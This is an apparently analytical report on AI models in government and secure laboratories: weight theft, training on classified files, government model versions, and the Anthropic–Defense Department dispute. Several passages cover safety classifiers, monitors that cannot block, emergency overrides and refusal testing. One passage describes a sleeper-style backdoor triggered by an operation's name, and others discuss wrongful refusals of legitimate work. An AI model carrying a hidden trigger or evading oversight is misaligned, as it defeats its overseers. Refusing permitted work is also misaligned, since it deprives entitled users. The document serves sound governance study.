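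A cyber laboratory should run malware only in disposable virtual machines, on different hardware from the server that holds the weights. In a biology laboratory, the agent could design an experiment, but a scientist should approve it before any software orders DNA or starts equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise denying agents write access to logs, so that a hijacked agent cannot erase the evidence.

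The laboratory's model may have abilities that the developer does not offer to the public, which makes it a more valuable target for anyone who wants to train a copy on its answers. With a limit of 200 answers a day per account, a thief with one account would need 5,000 days, almost 14 years, to collect a million answers. With 50 stolen accounts it would take 100 days, so the site also needs an overall limit. A thief who wants to copy only one skill may need far fewer answers, and no practical limit will stop such copying.

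Agents make these limits harder to set because one legitimate experiment may need thousands of answers in an afternoon. The laboratory can allow a high rate of requests inside the building and restrict how much text leaves it. A thief could then generate a million answers but would have trouble getting them out.

Official controls for such cases are not ready. NIST (2026) expected to finish its overlays for language models and agents in 2027. Its January outline assumes a moderate-impact system, so an intelligence agency or a laboratory that handles dangerous material would need stricter controls.

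### Training a model on the agency's own files

An agency may want a model that has learned its jargon and the connections between its files. The Decoder reports that the US Defense Department planned to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified data in accredited data centres, after a trial with unclassified data. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, a former OpenAI policy leader thought the main danger was inside the department, where people with different clearances might share one model.

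When a model retrieves secrets from a database, they stay there and the database can check every request. Training a model on secrets spreads them through its weights, where no database can check which facts it uses to answer each person. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose allowing people to use a trained model only if they are allowed to read every file in its training data.

Suppose Ana may read files 1, 2 and 3, Ben may read 2, 3 and 4, and Chloe may read 2 and 3. All three may use a model trained on files 2 and 3. If the agency adds file 1 to the training data, only Ana may use the model, and if it trains on all four files, nobody may. The agency therefore has to weigh training a model on more files against letting more people use it.

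Bhatt and colleagues treat this as a graph problem. They draw a line from each person to each file that person may read, then look for a group of people and a group of files in which every person has a line to every file. Files 2 and 3 with all three people give six lines, while files 1 to 3 with Ana alone give three. Finding the pair of groups with the most lines is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their shortcut takes each existing access list, collects all the files that everyone on it may read, and adds anyone else who may read them all. Microsoft uses an early version in Copilot Tuning, its product for training models on a company's own files.

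They argue that the usual alternatives are too weak. An output filter cannot identify which training file an answer came from. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model, but one secret operation may appear in hundreds of reports. Adding enough noise to hide them all would leave the model of little use.

Weights trained on classified files therefore need the highest classification level found in the training data, and every compartment. The same applies to checkpoints, backups and adapters, the small sets of weights that LoRA adds. Liu and colleagues cite research that treats adapters as a possible source for an attacker to reconstruct documents. An adapter is also easy to steal because it is small. At 1 megabit per second, a 200-megabyte adapter would take about 27 minutes to transfer, while a terabyte of weights would take 93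 days. An outbound transfer limit designed for the developer's model therefore gives the agency's adapter almost no protection.

The agency should keep the adapter in a separate file under its own key and let the TEE combine it with the developer's model in memory. A merged file would hold both parties' secrets, and the developer's engineers might lack the clearance to handle their own model.

Deleting a file is also harder after training. If the agency has to withdraw a report because it endangers an informant, the dependable remedy is to retrain from a version of the model that was never trained on the report, so the agency needs a record of which files each version was trained on. In a retrieval system, staff can delete the report from the library. They should then rebuild the index, because Liu and colleagues cite evidence that deleted embeddings can remain in some indexes, where an attacker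 can turn them back into text.

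## Government versions of models and who controls their safeguards

The developer has usually decided what a model will refuse to do, even though the agency using it can control who sees a file. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the incident and says Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

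Such refusals are hard to avoid in a model built for everyone. A poisoner and an official writing treatment guidelines might use identical words to ask how a nerve agent enters the body. A public model may also decline to summarise a report marked Secret, because a document with that marking has probably leaked if it appears on a public service. A defence ministry analyst, however, has to work with such documents as part of the job.

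### Ways to loosen a model for officials

A developer can train a separate version of its model for government. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at interpreting intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and important foreign languages. A person familiar with the models told Nextgov/FCW that they can run in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

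Retraining suits an isolated site because the new behaviour is in the weights and needs no outside service. But it gives everyone with access the same permissions, and correcting a mistake means training and testing another model. The weights of a version that refuses less are also more useful to a thief, so the developer has more reason to protect them.

Changing the threshold of a safety classifier is quicker and can be different for each group of users. Suppose a classifier gives a request for working exploit code a score that malicious requests receive 20 times as often as harmless ones. If the public sends one malicious request of this kind for every ten harmless ones, the odds that a request with this score is malicious are

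20 × 1 to 1 × 10, or 2 to 1,

so blocking it makes sense. If a vetted cyber laboratory sends one malicious request for every 1,000 harmless ones, the odds are 20 to 1,000. Blocking would then stop 50 legitimate requests for each malicious one. The laboratory needs a higher threshold even though the classifier and the text are the same. But this reasoning is only as good as the vetting, and a thief with a verified user's password gets the higher threshold too.

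Contractual exceptions change what customers may do with a model. According to the California court, the Defense Department's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, and had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy. These exceptions do not change the model's behaviour, so it may still refuse something the contract now permits, or do something the contract forbids.

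Developers also run special access programmes that give selected organisations models the public cannot use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The company briefed senior US officials before releasing the model externally, and later gave government partners access. It took the same approach when it released Mythos 5 in June.

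In such programmes the developer usually approves an organisation, which then decides which of its staff may use the model. Approval at that level may be too coarse for a large institution. Anthropic said in 2025 that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, would make AI available to more than 10,000 staff. Few of them would need help with dangerous subjects, so the laboratory would have to restrict access by project.

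### OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Department may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

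OpenAI relies on several protections to enforce these limits. The models run only in the cloud, so the Department cannot install them on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the training, classifiers and other technical safeguards around the model) and runs and updates the classifiers itself. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance stay involved. If the government breaks the contract, OpenAI can terminate it.

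The published contract language is looser than the three limits. It allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. If a future policy stopped requiring human control in some situation, this clause alone might no longer forbid the use. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not weaken it. The excerpt gives the date of the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, but it also refers more loosely to "applicable" directives and laws.

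OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which the cloud-only rule prevents. This is a good argument about weapons that must work without a network link. But a weapon with a reliable link could in principle receive its targets from a model in a data centre, and enforcing the limit would then depend on the classifiers, the staff and the contract.

On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger language on surveillance, under which the system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

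### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Department began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The company already had a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the California court, the Department wanted Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language.

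Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and said he would label the company a supply chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The Department used two laws for the label, one of which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Because there were two laws, Anthropic had to challenge the label in two courts, which reached opposite results.

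| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the label | A 2010 defence procurement provision, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Central reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism and had no evidence of planned sabotage | The Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work |
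| What the Department may do | Choose another supplier, but not impose the wider penalties | Remove Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work |

The California ruling also covers the president's order to other federal agencies. The Washington ruling concerns only the Defense Department, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

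On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published in late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

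### Who should set the limits

The Department argues that suppliers should not be able to forbid lawful uses, on grounds of democratic accountability. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but nobody elected the managers of an AI company. In the February meeting, Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the Department.

Depending on a supplier's judgement also raises a practical worry. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration's position, Thayer (2026) points to the uncertainty for military operations when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. At a hearing in May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).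 A commander could hardly rely on calling a supplier for permission during an attack, but Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

Anthropic also accepts that the government, not a private company, makes military decisions. Amodei defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet do it reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. The developer has seen how its model fails in training and testing, and may know of weaknesses that a customer has not found. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Officials could therefore comply with the law while building a system that legislators never considered.

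The bans on weapons and surveillance uses need different remedies. Tests could settle whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon, and the Department might be better placed than Anthropic to run them under realistic conditions. A developer that bans weapons use because of reliability should say what test results would lead it to lift the ban. Testing can't settle how much surveillance a country should allow, but legislators could set one rule for all suppliers. Until they do, the limits will vary from contract to contract.

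OpenAI's new surveillance clause forbids "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, but Anthropic was also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans "than the user intended". For example, an analyst who asked a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts might receive unrequested profiles of dozens of citizens. The clause's wording probably doesn't cover such a case, though the other laws cited in OpenAI's contract may.

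The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic says the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Thayer says a company may criticise the government and decline its business. They disagree about what the government may do to a company that offers its product with conditions. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the Washington ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

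The power a developer gains by refusing a use depends on its competitors. If an equally good competitor accepts the use, the government loses little and the use goes ahead. If every leading developer refuses, their contracts together restrict the government much as a law would, but without anyone having voted for it. This is possible, since OpenAI says several other leading developers generally share its three limits. The case for letting developers set limits is therefore strongest when the agency has a real choice of suppliers, but that is also when one developer's limits achieve least.

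### What each side can check

Anthropic could not enforce its limits on Claude Gov, although much of this argument assumes that a developer can. The limits in the Department's usage policy were purely contractual. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, whereas Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

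| | Claude Gov at the Defense Department | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Systems of the Department and its contractors | Cloud only |
| Changes after deployment | The model stays fixed until the Department approves a replacement | OpenAI can update its classifiers |
| What the developer can see | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Enough to "independently verify" its limits, according to OpenAI |
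| Who might be surprised | The developer, by a forbidden use | The agency, by a new block |

The Department first feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The California court found that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it. The evidence came from Anthropic's own executives, but the government did not dispute it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter the next version before delivery. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes one of them, Eric Hamilton, as saying the government worried that the company would "manipulate the software" instead of just objecting.

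Attestation could give the agency and the developer part of the assurance each wants. If the attestation report covers the weights, the agency can confirm that it is running the version of the model it tested. The developer can confirm that its classifier is running, provided the agency shares the report. But the report cannot show whether the model will refuse a future urgent request, or whether officials are using the model for something the contract forbids but the classifier does not recognise.

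With attestation, the agency and the developer would also have to decide how to handle updates. If the agency must test each new classifier before approving its measurement, the developer may have to wait weeks to fix a newly discovered way around its safeguards. If the developer can update the classifier at any time, as OpenAI's "full discretion" suggests, a faulty update could block legitimate work during a crisis. The parties could agree that updates take effect immediately but that the agency may return to the last tested version for a few days.

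Staff with clearance can notice problems that checking a model's hash would not reveal. An engineer on site can see that a classifier keeps blocking a legitimate team and fix it the same day, without sending classified examples to the developer. A safety researcher may notice that officials have started using a summarising tool to choose targets. However, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each conversation can read only 240 in an eight-hour shift, or 2.4% of the total at a ministry with 10,000 conversations a day. OpenAI says its researchers will be "in the loop" but does not specify how much they can read or whether they can stop a particular use.

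The government these employees are watching can also withdraw their clearance, and secrecy rules may prevent them from telling their own managers what they have seen. Asking questions can have consequences too. One of the Department's complaints against Anthropic was that an executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic took no action to stop that use, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to it. Contracts should therefore state whom on-site staff may tell about a concern, and protect them for doing so.

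Contract terms can cover uses that no classifier can recognise, but the developer can enforce them only if it discovers a breach. If it cannot see prompts or classifier scores, it might learn of a breach only from a journalist or a whistleblower. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement. If a model runs on isolated government machines, it would keep working after the developer ended the contract, unless the agency removed it or the developer had kept control of the decryption key. Keeping that control would bring back the risk of a sudden cut-off, which is a greater worry for governments that depend on a foreign developer.

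### Letting urgent work through

The agency needs a way to get past a mistaken block without having to reach the developer. One option is an emergency override that lets two authorised officials switch the classifier from blocking requests to recording them, for one team and for a few hours. The program in the TEE would record each switch in a tamper-evident log, and the developer would later receive the number and length of the overrides, but not the requests.

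This would give the developer less control than a veto but more information than Anthropic had about Claude Gov. Two overrides in a year would suggest real emergencies. If the agency used the override daily, that would suggest that the threshold is wrong or that the agency is ignoring the agreement, and the developer could then ask for an explanation or decline to supply the next version. An override cannot remove refusals that come from the model's training, so for those the agency would need a second model with different training on standby.

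Testing models before deployment can reduce the need for overrides. The Defense Department and cloud providers already test each new Claude model for security and behaviour before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations.

A contract could set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals for such tests. A model that refused one legitimate request in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of answering 3,000 independent test requests without a refusal. If a model refused none of the 3,000, the agency could therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. In a ministry with 10,000 conversations a day, that could still mean up to ten wrongful refusals daily. The test requests also have to resemble the agency's work, and those written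 in peacetime may miss the subjects that matter in a war.

Ordinary tests cannot rule out deliberate sabotage, however many are run. A model trained to give bad advice only when a prompt names a particular operation would pass every test that does not contain the name. This possibility is the strongest version of the Department's concern about future models. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the Washington ruling, said at the May hearing that the worry remained even without a kill switch. But the concern applies to every supplier. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its argument depended on whether it could trust the company.

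Little of the testing is public. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but its announcement contains no refusal rates or other results. The California order describes the Department's method without giving scores. OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, but gives no measurements. Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Neither company's judgement can replace test data, because the two were competing for the same customer.

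An evaluator with clearance could publish useful results without revealing secret prompts. For each government version, the evaluator could report how often the model refused legitimate tasks, how often it helped with prohibited ones, and how both rates compared with those of the public version. The evaluator would have to repeat the tests with each new model or classifier, because results for one version may not apply to the next.
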